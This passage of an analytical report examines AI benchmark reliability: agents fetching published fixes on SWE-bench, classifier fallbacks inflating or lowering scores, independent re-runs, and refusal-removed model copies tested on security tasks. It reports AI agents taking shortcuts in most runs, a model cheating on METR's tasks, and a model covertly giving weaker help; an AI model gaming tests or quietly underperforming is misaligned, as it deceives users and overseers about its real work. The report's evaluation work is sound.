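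The same three models also judged the runs by reading the full record of each one and voting on whether the agent had tried to use the published fix, the project's later history, its memory of the real code or another source of hints. The researchers repeated the runs with an added instruction to write an original solution using only the files provided, and ran both versions with and without internet access. All figures in the table are percentages, with the ordinary prompt first and the added instruction second.

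| Model | Internet | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Pass@1 | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 60.7 → 14.2 | 80.6 → 73.4 | −7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 58.7 → 13.7 | 71.2 → 73.1 | +1.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | On | 84.7 → 9.8 | 87.7 → 75.3 | −12.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Off | 83.3 → 9.4 | 75.1 → 75.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | On | 90.1 → 13.8 | 89.6 → 76.9 | −12.7 |
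| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Off | 91.0 → 13.2 | 76.9 → 79.0 | +2.1 |

Agents attempted a shortcut in 58.7% to 91.0% of ordinary runs, and the instruction cut this to between 9.4% and 14.2%. The paper reports that pass@1 fell by 0.1 to 12.7 percentage points, but that range leaves out the two scores that rose. The instruction lowered pass@1 by 7 points or more when agents had internet access and by almost nothing when they didn't.

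The drop therefore seems to come mainly from agents no longer fetching the published fix. Switching off the internet under the ordinary prompt lowered scores by 9.4 to 12.7 pp, about as much as the instruction did. Losing access to published fixes may also explain much of the 14-point fall that Cursor found on SWE-bench Pro when it sealed off project histories and restricted internet access.

The share of tasks on which agents took a shortcut was far larger than the drop in score. With the internet on, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed with the help of a successful shortcut in 72.1% of all its runs. The instruction reduced that to 5.7%, yet the model's score fell by less than 13 percentage points, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks without a shortcut.

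The drop also doesn't measure how much agents rely on memory. Models were instructed not to recall the real code, but the instruction can't make them forget it. In ordinary runs without the internet, the judges found that recalled code had helped in 23% to 34% of cases. With the instruction, that fell to between 4% and 9%, and scores hardly changed. The agents may not have needed what they remembered, or they may have kept using it without mentioning it in their reasoning. The judges are also least reliable here. When two of the researchers checked some of the Qwen runs without internet, they agreed with the judges only 70% of the time about whether a shortcut had worked.

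The ordinary prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking things up, so "cheating" may be too strong a word. A programmer at work would sensibly search for an existing fix. But the score is supposed to predict how well a model handles newly discovered faults, which have no published fix.

Keeping solutions private works better than relying on agents not to look for them. On DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks whose solutions have never been published, agents tried shortcuts about as often, in 55.5% to 89.1% of ordinary runs. But shortcuts contributed to a pass in at most 7.7% of runs, and the instruction changed scores by −5.6 to +4.7 percentage points.

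### What the people in charge would accept

Passing good tests without outside help may still not be enough. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, also care whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features alone. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tests how far their judgment differs from the grader's. (METR is a research group that evaluates AI models, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

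METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The patches covered 95 tasks, and nearly all had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them, so reviewers evidently disagree or standards change. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the automatic grader (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points lower before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the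 automatic grader.

Maintainers rejected some patches over style, but they rejected others because the patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Objections to small details can't explain the whole gap, because METR got a similar result when it counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be much larger or smaller today.

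METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where the grader had rejected a valid repair. That is far fewer than Aggarwal and Hu's figures suggest, but 27 tasks is a small sample, and getting a maintainer's approval is harder than passing a loosened test.

### How a benchmark could hide damage from removing refusals

When an original model is compared with its refusal-removed copy, both fail an impossible test, so that test only reduces the number of tasks on which a difference could appear. A weak test can hide a loss of ability, because the copy may still pass with worse code. The short coding tests in Young's study could also hide a loss in this way. Yu and colleagues note that an earlier project, EvalPlus, found the tests in HumanEval and MBPP insufficient and added 80 times as many.

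Contamination could also hide a loss, if memorised answers survive an edit that harms problem solving. This is an inference, and no published study seems to have tested it. Suppose an original model solves 70% of the 500 Verified tasks, 30% from memory and 40% by working them out. If removing refusals makes it fail a tenth of the tasks it had worked out but leaves its memory intact, its score falls to 66%, a drop of 1.4 standard errors that most readers would call noise. If the model had worked out all 70%, the same damage would lower its score to 63%, a drop of 2.4 standard errors.

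A model may keep its knowledge even after losing some of its coding skill. In Young's tests, the copy that lost the most on MBPP did almost as well as its original on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. But recalling a patch word for word differs from knowing some chemistry, and exact recall might be more fragile. If so, a contaminated benchmark would exaggerate the damage to coding skill.

A tester could find out by running the original and the copy on each task in both the familiar repository and Chen and colleagues' disguised version. If the copy trailed by 2 pp on the familiar version and by 8 pp on the disguised one, it had probably lost skill and relied on memory for the familiar tasks. The tester would need to compare results task by task and repeat the runs, because from the totals alone, a 6-point change in the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors on 500 tasks.

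The internet should be off for all these runs. In DreamFast's tests, copies with refusals removed followed instructions slightly less well than the original, so they might also be more likely to ignore an instruction to work independently. A copy that looked up more fixes could outscore the original without being any better at programming.

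## Scores with safeguards switched on and off

Even on a sound test, one model can get credit for another's answers. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Testers have to decide whether to count those answers, and on one science test Fable 5 ranks either second or 94th depending on that decision.

### Which version earned which score

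The extra classifiers that set Fable 5 apart from Claude Mythos 5 screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building advanced AI models, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. When they flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. A developer whose software calls the model directly gets a refusal by default, but can turn on fallback to Opus 4.8.

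The system card reports some scores for one version, some for the other and a few for both (in per cent):

| Version tested | Benchmarks and scores |
|---|---|
| Both (Mythos 5, then Fable 5) | SWE-bench Verified 95.5, 95.0; SWE-bench Pro 80.3, 80.0; Terminal-Bench 2.1 88.0, 84.3; OSWorld-Verified 85.0, 85.0 |
| Mythos 5 only | GPQA Diamond 94.1; Humanity's Last Exam 59.0 without tools; ArxivMath 78.5; RiemannBench 55.0; CritPt (physics research) 28.6; ProgramBench 84–93 |
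| Fable 5 only | FrontierCode Diamond 29.3; CursorBench 72.9; OfficeQA Pro 57.9; AutomationBench 17.4 |

Fable 5's scores in the summary table include any answers from Opus 4.8. The columns are clearly labelled, but most of the science and mathematics results are for Mythos 5, which few customers can use. The 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, for example, is Mythos 5's score, not Fable 5's. Anthropic gives no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the benchmark involves rebuilding a compiled program, which the cybersecurity classifiers block.

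The Legal Agent Benchmark scores don't show how much the safeguards affect performance, because the two models were tested on different tasks. Mythos 5 scored 16.9% on the public tasks, and Fable 5 scored 13.3% on a separate, unpublished set.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score within half a point of each other on the two SWE-bench tests, a difference well within chance. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scores 3.7 points lower, and the classifiers interrupted 20.9% of its attempts. If its other attempts went as well as Mythos 5's, the interrupted ones were about 18 percentage points less likely to succeed. That figure is rough, because the 3.7-point gap is at most 1.6 standard errors. Opus 4.8, which takes over the interrupted attempts, trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the full test. The drop on interrupted attempts may be larger because finishing a half-done task is harder than starting one, or because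 the classifiers mostly interrupt tasks on which Mythos 5's lead is largest.

### Three scores from the same answers

Suppose the classifiers block a share *f* of the tasks, the main model gets a share *a* of the remaining tasks right, and the fallback model gets a share *b* of the blocked ones right. A tester can then report any of three scores:

- *a*, which leaves the blocked tasks out
- (1 − *f*)*a*, which counts them as failures
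- (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*, which counts the fallback model's answers

The testing company Vals AI calculated the last two scores for GPQA Diamond. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, as well as the two rankings.

Vals AI's page doesn't give the share of GPQA questions that the classifiers blocked, but the two scores imply that it was between 37.6% and 44.4%. The difference between the scores comes from blocked questions that the fallback model answered correctly. These were 37.62% of all questions, so at least that share was blocked. The original model correctly answered 55.56% of all questions without the fallback, so at most 44.4% were blocked.

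A single estimate needs one more assumption. If Fable 5 did as well on the questions it answered as Mythos 5 did on the whole test, then *a* is 94.1% and

*f* = 1 − 0.5556 / 0.941 ≈ 0.41

That is about 81 of the 198 questions, and it implies that Opus 4.8 got about 92% of them right. These figures assume that Vals AI scored one set of answers in two ways, as The Batch describes. A share near 40% is plausible for a test of graduate-level science, because Anthropic set Fable 5 to fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry.

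So the classifiers took away about two fifths of the test, yet the score with fallback is only a point below Mythos 5's. The cost of fallback is

cost = *f* × (the main model's accuracy on the blocked tasks − *b*)

On GPQA Diamond the second factor is tiny because Opus 4.8 answers these questions nearly as well as the stronger model. Blocking the same share of tasks lowers the score far more when those tasks are hard for the weaker model.

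Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the number of blocked tasks for the September successor, so no estimate is needed. The last two rows of the table are derived from Vals AI's counts. The "SRE" in SRE Bench stands for site reliability engineering, which means keeping online services running.

| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks that used a fallback model | 23 | 195 |
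| Score with fallback (%) | 85.0 | 22.9 |
| Score with those tasks as failures (%) | 79.0 | 10.7 |
| Success on tasks without fallback (%) | 86.5 | 41.8 |
| Success on tasks with fallback (%) | 69.6 | 16.4 |

The three scores on SRE Bench are 10.7%, 22.9% and 41.8%, and each correctly measures something different. The highest is the least reliable measure of the model's ability because it covers only the 67 tasks that the classifiers didn't block, which may have been easier than the 195 they blocked.

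### How other testers handled it

Artificial Analysis (2026) included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 in Fable 5's scores. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 64.9. Opus 4.8 handled part of the work on about 8% of tasks. Artificial Analysis had helped Anthropic with evaluation before the release, so it wasn't fully independent.

The scoring rule matters much less when the share of fallback questions is this small. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with 9% of the questions passed to Opus 4.8, which scored about 46% on its own. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions passed to it, it supplied about 4 of Fable 5's 53 points. Counting those questions as failures would lower Fable 5's score to 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8, and leaving them out would raise it to about 54%.

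Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, separates the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those Opus 4.8 took over partway. According to The Batch, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall, compared with 24.0% overall for GPT-5.5.

The 22.0% average doesn't quite fit The Batch's statement that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. If 35% of the tasks averaged 17.6% and the rest averaged 22.8%, the overall average would be 21.0%. An average of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of the results came from interrupted tasks. The 35% and 15% may count different things, such as tasks with any refusal and tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. The 17.6% also doesn't show how the switch affected the score, since the interrupted tasks may have been harder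 or easier than the rest.

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days. The tests use private puzzles, which lose their value if they leak. Anthropic keeps the data to detect attacks and reduce false alarms, and says it won't train on it.

Separating the tasks works only if the model answers enough of them. The biology software company LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks, and on one of them the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. A score on seven tasks has a standard error of up to 19 percentage points, and LatchBio sensibly didn't read much into the numbers. On another benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in another, so *f* depends on the harness as well as the model and the test.

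A careless tester might not notice any of this. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that by default the software scores a refusal, typically as a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Testers can set the software to stop with an error instead, and it records which model produced each answer. According to The Batch, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, records the switch to another model in a separate log and not in the answer.

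At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI models and didn't tell the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch. For the short time this safeguard was in place, outside testers couldn't count how often it was applied, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced it with a visible refusal or fallback, and testers can set refusals aside when scoring.

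### The same weights, ten points lower

Anthropic suspended access to both models soon after the launch, and Fable 5 returned in July. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that it came back with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flags more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. Mercor, which runs its own benchmarks, tested both releases (pass@1 in per cent):

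| Test | June release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | about 65 | 54.8 |
| – Integration tasks | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| – Observability tasks | 69.7 | 50.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6 | 43.3 |

Nearly all of the drop came from observability tasks, which involve finding faults from the kind of records that running software produces. The percentages are consistent with 100 tasks of each type and three attempts at each task. If so, the observability score fell by about three to five standard errors, and the fall in the integration score is negligible by that measure. The score on APEX-Agents, which covers professional work outside software, barely changed.

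Mercor remarks that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis, as opposed to construction". The classifier is a better explanation for this than a general decline in the model, because debugging a live service resembles security work and a general decline should also have shown up on the other tests. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought the returning model had become stupider, until the testing group BridgeBench showed that its weights were unchanged and that Opus 4.8 was getting the hardest tasks.

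Mercor doesn't say how many tasks Opus 4.8 took over, and the drop is surprisingly large if the only cause was substituting one model for another. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE as a whole. If it does about as well on observability tasks, the classifier would have had to reroute about 80% of them to lower the score by 19 points. Perhaps it rerouted that many. If not, interrupting a task must lower the score more than giving the whole task to Opus 4.8 would.

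By September the safeguards had changed again. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers block 60% fewer harmless requests. According to paddo, the launch page gives scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks. In a footnote there, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened, which suggests that it ran the test before it finished refining them. The version of Fable 5.1 that customers received may therefore score higher than the published 55.8%.

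paddo calls the 5.1-point gap real on the grounds that each score has a standard error of about two points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly three, so the numbers alone are only suggestive, though the interventions themselves are not in doubt. paddo also points out that Anthropic used a harsher rule on two other tests, OSWorld and AutomationBench, where a task scored zero if the safeguards intervened. Readers therefore can't assume one rule for all of Fable 5.1's scores.

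Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two November releases again share one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. It also says that Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Nobody seems to have published Fable 5.2's scores with and without fallback, so we don't know how much its safeguards affect them. The figures for 5 and 5.1 are a poor guide because the classifiers also changed between those releases.

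### Capability or delivered service

The Batch argues that testers should measure what customers receive. A score without the classifiers measures a product the public can't buy. paddo likewise describes the published Fable figure as the score "of the model you are allowed", and credits Anthropic with honesty for printing it beside the higher one. Mythos 5's scores are also harder to trust, because most outside testers have no access to the model and the scores come almost entirely from the company that sells it. Anyone with an account can check Fable 5's scores.

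People who want to measure a model's capability can object that a blended score partly reflects another model's work. About 40% of Fable 5's correct answers on GPQA Diamond came from Opus 4.8. The Batch concedes that the delivered service can also change, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. APEX-SWE shows how much a score can then move even though the model stays the same. Anyone tracking AI progress, or asking what the model could do if its safeguards failed, needs the score without safeguards.

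Benchmarks can also exaggerate how often a customer would encounter the classifiers. Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions it performs as well as Mythos 5. On GPQA Diamond, the fallback rate was about 40%. But the average across all sessions probably understates how often biologists encounter the classifiers. All of LatchBio's long tasks ended in refusals, and outside its biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically four commands in.

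The service a user gets also depends on the setup. For someone using Anthropic's apps, the score with fallback is the right one. For a developer who leaves fallback off, a refusal is a failure, at least until the software tries another model. Fable 5's rank of 94th on GPQA Diamond is a fair description of what that developer gets, but it is absurd as a measure of how much science the model knows.

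The most useful figures a tester can publish are *f*, *a* and *b*, because customers can then substitute their own share of blocked requests. Based on Vals AI's Terminal-Bench results for Fable 5.1, a team whose work triggers the classifiers 2% of the time would lose about 0.3 points to fallback, assuming the model would have done as well on the blocked tasks as on the others. A team that triggers them half the time would lose more than 8 points and might do better with a different model.

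### Why this is not a test of removing safety training

Mythos 5 scores 3.7 points higher than Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench because it runs without the safety classifiers. Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the model's weights, so the gap doesn't show whether removing its safety training would weaken it.

Mythos 5 has also had its own safety training. In a passage that paddo quotes, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 with fallback measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1, which lacks the extra classifiers, would have refused.

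Comparing the final Mythos 5 with its "helpful-only" version would help show whether safety training changed the model's abilities. Anthropic made the helpful-only version for its tests of biological and chemical risk. According to the system card, the company did not directly compare the two versions' performance, but expected their abilities in those areas to be broadly similar.

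## Independent re-runs: what they confirm and where they disagree

Most outsiders have access to neither Anthropic's helpful-only model nor the finished Mythos 5, so they can't compare the two. When outsiders can download a model or pay to use it, they can check the vendor's scores themselves. But there are several kinds of check, and a score may pass one and fail another.

### Three ways to check a score

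Repeating a test with the vendor's settings shows whether the vendor reported the result accurately and whether the tester is running the model properly. It can't show that the settings were fair or that the test was any good, because it reuses both.

Independent testers can re-run the same tasks with their own settings to see how much a score depends on the vendor's choices and to compare rival models under equal conditions. A score lower than the vendor's is hard to interpret, because the tester's harness may be worse.

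A tester can also use new tasks to check the claim behind a score, for example that a model codes as well as a rival. This is the best protection against contamination and against vendors choosing favourable benchmarks. It can't prove the vendor's score wrong, because it is a different test.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did all three with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA Diamond score to rule out errors in its own set-up. It ran SWE-bench Verified with a plain agent harness and a fixed token budget. It also used tests that aren't public, including PortBench, in which an agent rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. The table compares the model's scores, in per cent, with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

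| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 63 | 46 |

DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both can be right about the tests they ran. Contamination may have helped the model on the familiar benchmarks, but it can't fully explain the gap, because the model also trails on the security puzzles, which come from a public platform.

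CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them. The benchmarks could still happen to suit American models, and CAISI, as a US government body, has an interest in how Chinese models compare.

An independent score isn't automatically the better one, as the SWE-bench result shows. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74%, while Vals AI, which is also independent, listed it at 96.4% in September. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. DeepSeek may also have updated the model between the two tests. The 74% is useful for comparing the model with others that CAISI ran the same way, but it is a poor measure of the most the model can do.

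### Where company scores hold up

Independent re-runs have mostly confirmed companies' scores on short question tests. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight models, one from each developer, released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. For DeepSeek's R1, the figures were 71.5% and 71.7%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

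Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference across all seven was only 1.1 percentage points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this comparison is too small to show whether developers have a slight tendency to publish their better runs.

Disagreements are larger when a company makes a broad claim about coding. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 and agreed that the model was probably the best open-weight one for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, a gap of about three standard errors. CAISI found it significantly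 weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another outside tester, found a much smaller gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. It rated GLM-5.2 at 1524 and GPT-5.5 at 1514 on GDPval-AA v2, its main test of practical agent work. On CAISI's PortBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, nearly twice as much as GLM-5.2. The tests cover different work, so both results could be right.

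CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that specifies how the model should lay out its explanation, final answer and confidence. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, so an outsider who didn't use it could easily have accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

Outside testers also have to decide how to score results. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. According to eWEEK (2026), a technology news site, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

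As with Vals AI's two GPQA scores for Fable 5, the scoring rule accounts for nearly all of the difference. The 270-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so the test can't measure such long horizons.

### The o3 dispute in hindsight

The best-known dispute between a company and an outside tester was over OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. The released model solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in 2025.

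The two results came from different conditions and different versions of the problem set. OpenAI had also announced a much lower score for o3, and the higher score probably relied on far more computing power than customers could use. According to systems-analysis.ru, OpenAI used a version with 180 problems, and the collection had grown to 300 by the end of February 2025. Suspicion remained partly because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

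In June 2026, Epoch AI announced a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed. OpenAI's scores and Epoch AI's re-run both predate those corrections, so even perfect agreement between them would not have shown that the scores were right.

### Claims by publishers of altered copies

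Publishers of refusal-removed models get much less scrutiny than companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. CAISI warns that people can remove GLM-5.2's refusals through abliteration, but it did not test any altered copies. Abliterlitics and a tester on LessWrong have checked a few refusal-removed models, but for most of them users have only the publisher's claims.

The company abliteration.ai, which offers access to altered models, promises in *Does abliteration ruin model quality?* that these models keep more than 95% of the original's benchmark scores when the alteration is "applied correctly". The page names four tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and HumanEval) but no models, sample sizes or individual scores. Its table lists the 95% as a target.

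A model that fell from 80% to 76% on HumanEval would have kept just 95% of its score, after losing six or seven of the 164 problems. Keeping 95% is plausible as an average over several tests, since Young's 42 copies lost only about half a point on average. But a claim that models keep 95% on every test would often fail. Eight of the 13 altered models that Arditi and colleagues tested kept less than 95% of their TruthfulQA scores, though one was only just under.

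Fontes (2026), in *GLM-5.2-Ablated-4L*, makes a bolder claim about one altered copy of GLM-5.2, that removing refusals preserved its capability and in several cases improved it. Fontes gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Questions | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 100 | 68 | 82 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 81 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 94 | 91 |

Fontes takes the 14-point gain on MMLU-Pro as evidence that safety training had been suppressing the model's factual recall. But the same copy lost 13 points on HumanEval. The loss is better supported, at about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, compared with 2.3 for the gain.

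The original's scores also look too low. In CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a hard test, so 68% on MMLU-Pro is surprising. Young measured 85.6% on MMLU-Pro and 92.7% on HumanEval for Gemma 4 31B, a model less than a tenth the size. A short output limit or a strict answer format may have lowered the original's scores more than the copy's, as the length limit did in Abliterlitics' first run of Qwen3.5-27B. That wouldn't explain the drop in coding, which may be real damage or a separate formatting problem.

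Fontes's grading went wrong at least once, on GPQA, where every version, including the original, scored 0%. Fontes blames a broken grader and leaves the test out. A less obvious fault, such as wrongly rejecting a fifth of the answers, could go unnoticed.

The published copy also had the highest MMLU-Pro score of seven altered versions. All seven beat the original on MMLU-Pro and fell below it on HumanEval. But Fontes gives only one score for the original on each test, so chance variation in those two scores could produce the whole pattern, as with Young's Olmo 3.1 copies on HumanEval.

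To believe either publisher, a reader would need:

- **Enough questions.** With scores near 70%, two models tested on 100 questions must differ by about 13 points to reach two standard errors. With 1,000 questions, 4 points would be enough.
- **The same harness for both models**, including the prompts, chat template, output limit and grader. Fontes used the same serving software and hardware throughout but doesn't list the other settings, and abliteration.ai gives no settings at all.
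- **The share of answers each model completed.** Neither publisher reports it.
- **Repeated runs**, particularly of the original. Neither publisher reports any.

Question-by-question results would help even more, because they would allow a paired comparison. Without these details, the two publishers' figures are testable advertising claims and shouldn't count as evidence that capability survives.

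### A paired test of security agents

*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, November 2026) reports the kind of paired results that those publishers leave out. It tests whether altered models succeed at more security tasks. Zabihi and Pelaseyed run Superagent Technologies, a security company, and declare no ties to the models' makers beyond some donated testing credits.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed used two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, each with an altered copy from another publisher. Each original and its copy ran as agents on the same tasks, with the same harness and limits. The copies' chat templates could have spoiled the comparison, as one did for Fafuła. The templates for GLM and its copy differed, but they produced identical text for four sample conversations. They did not check whether the copies refused less or whether their publishers had changed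 anything else.

The agents worked in sealed test environments on two benchmarks. CVE-Bench contains web applications with real, known flaws. Each flaw appears in two tasks, one with a description of the flaw and one without. One flaw's environment didn't work, which left 39 flaws and 78 tasks. In CyberGym, an agent gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to find an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. The researchers used 120 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, each from a different software project.

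| Comparison | Both passed | Only the original | Only the copy | Neither | Total passes, original → copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 11 | 6 | 3 | 58 | 17 → 14 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 10 | 7 | 9 | 94 | 17 → 19 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 20 | 3 | 3 | 52 | 23 → 23 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 16 | 6 | 20 | 78 | 22 → 36 |

The first three comparisons are inconclusive, and a moderate loss or gain is possible in each. DeepSeek lost 3.8 percentage points on CVE-Bench, with a 95% interval from a loss of 12.8 to a gain of 3.8. GLM's two versions had equal totals on the same benchmark, with an interval of 6.4 points either way, and they passed partly different tasks.

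The altered GLM did better on CyberGym by 11.7 percentage points. This was the only one of the four results to pass the researchers' significance test.

### Twenty tasks against six

The exact McNemar test uses only the 26 CyberGym tasks that one GLM version passed and the other failed, leaving out the 94 that both passed or both failed. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 26 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The copy passed 20 of them and the original passed the other 6.

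There are 2<sup>26</sup>, or 67,108,864, equally likely ways for the 26 tosses to fall. The number in which the original wins six or fewer is

C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,6) = 313,912

where C(26,6), for example, is the number of ways to choose 6 tasks from 26. Dividing gives 0.0047. A split just as lopsided in the original's favour would have been equally surprising, so the test doubles this:

p = 2 × 313,912 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.009

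So a split this uneven would occur by chance slightly less than 1% of the time. But Zabihi and Pelaseyed had planned four such comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look striking by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest of the four p-values by four, which gives 0.037, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

If one of the copy's 20 wins had been a tie, the split would have been 19 to 6. The same calculation would then give a p-value of 0.015, or 0.059 after the correction, which is above the threshold. Many readers would dismiss that result, even though the measured gain would hardly have changed, falling from 11.7 to 10.8 points.

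Each model tried each task only once, so the result on any single task could easily have been different. The researchers set the temperature to 0, but Bjarnason and colleagues found variation even at that setting, and the same amount of variation here would be about two of the 120 tasks.

In other runs in the study, at maximum effort, the original DeepSeek passed 22 CVE-Bench tasks and its copy passed 14. The original passed nine tasks that the copy failed, and the copy passed one that the original failed. The p-value is 0.02, or 0.035 when the test treats the two versions of each flaw as linked. This wasn't one of the four planned comparisons, so the result is worth following up but isn't firm evidence of harm.

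More reasoning effort didn't always help. On the first 20 CyberGym tasks, the original DeepSeek passed six at high effort and none at maximum. At maximum effort, the longer reasoning may have made it run out of time, since each task had a 20-minute limit.

### Whether refusals explain the gain

If the altered GLM did better because it refused less, the original should have refused some of the tasks that only the altered version passed. Zabihi and Pelaseyed looked at 41 cases across both model families where only the altered version passed, and none of the original's records had a refusal label. The original reached its step limit in 18 cases, and in one it ended the task itself after 37 calls to the model. In the other 22, the records show no clear finish.

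This doesn't prove that the originals never refused, because another AI model did the labelling and saw only excerpts. For 296 of the 650 runs by original models, the excerpt contained none of the agent's own prose. But the step limits are another possible explanation, because a copy that reaches an answer in fewer steps would gain from them even if neither version ever refused.

A separate test of prompts also provides little evidence that refusals are the explanation. When the researchers told the original models that the work was an authorised exercise in an isolated environment, DeepSeek's passes on CVE-Bench rose from 17 to 24, which could be chance, and GLM's fell from 23 to 21.

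### The same tasks, the opposite ranking

Zabihi and Pelaseyed also obtained results for original and altered versions of both model families from commercial services that host them. A company called New Measure supplied the credits for these runs, and the researchers say the records are not independent replications. For GLM, the hosted versions reversed the CyberGym ranking on exactly the same 120 tasks:

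| Source of results | Original passed | Copy passed | Only the original | Only the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
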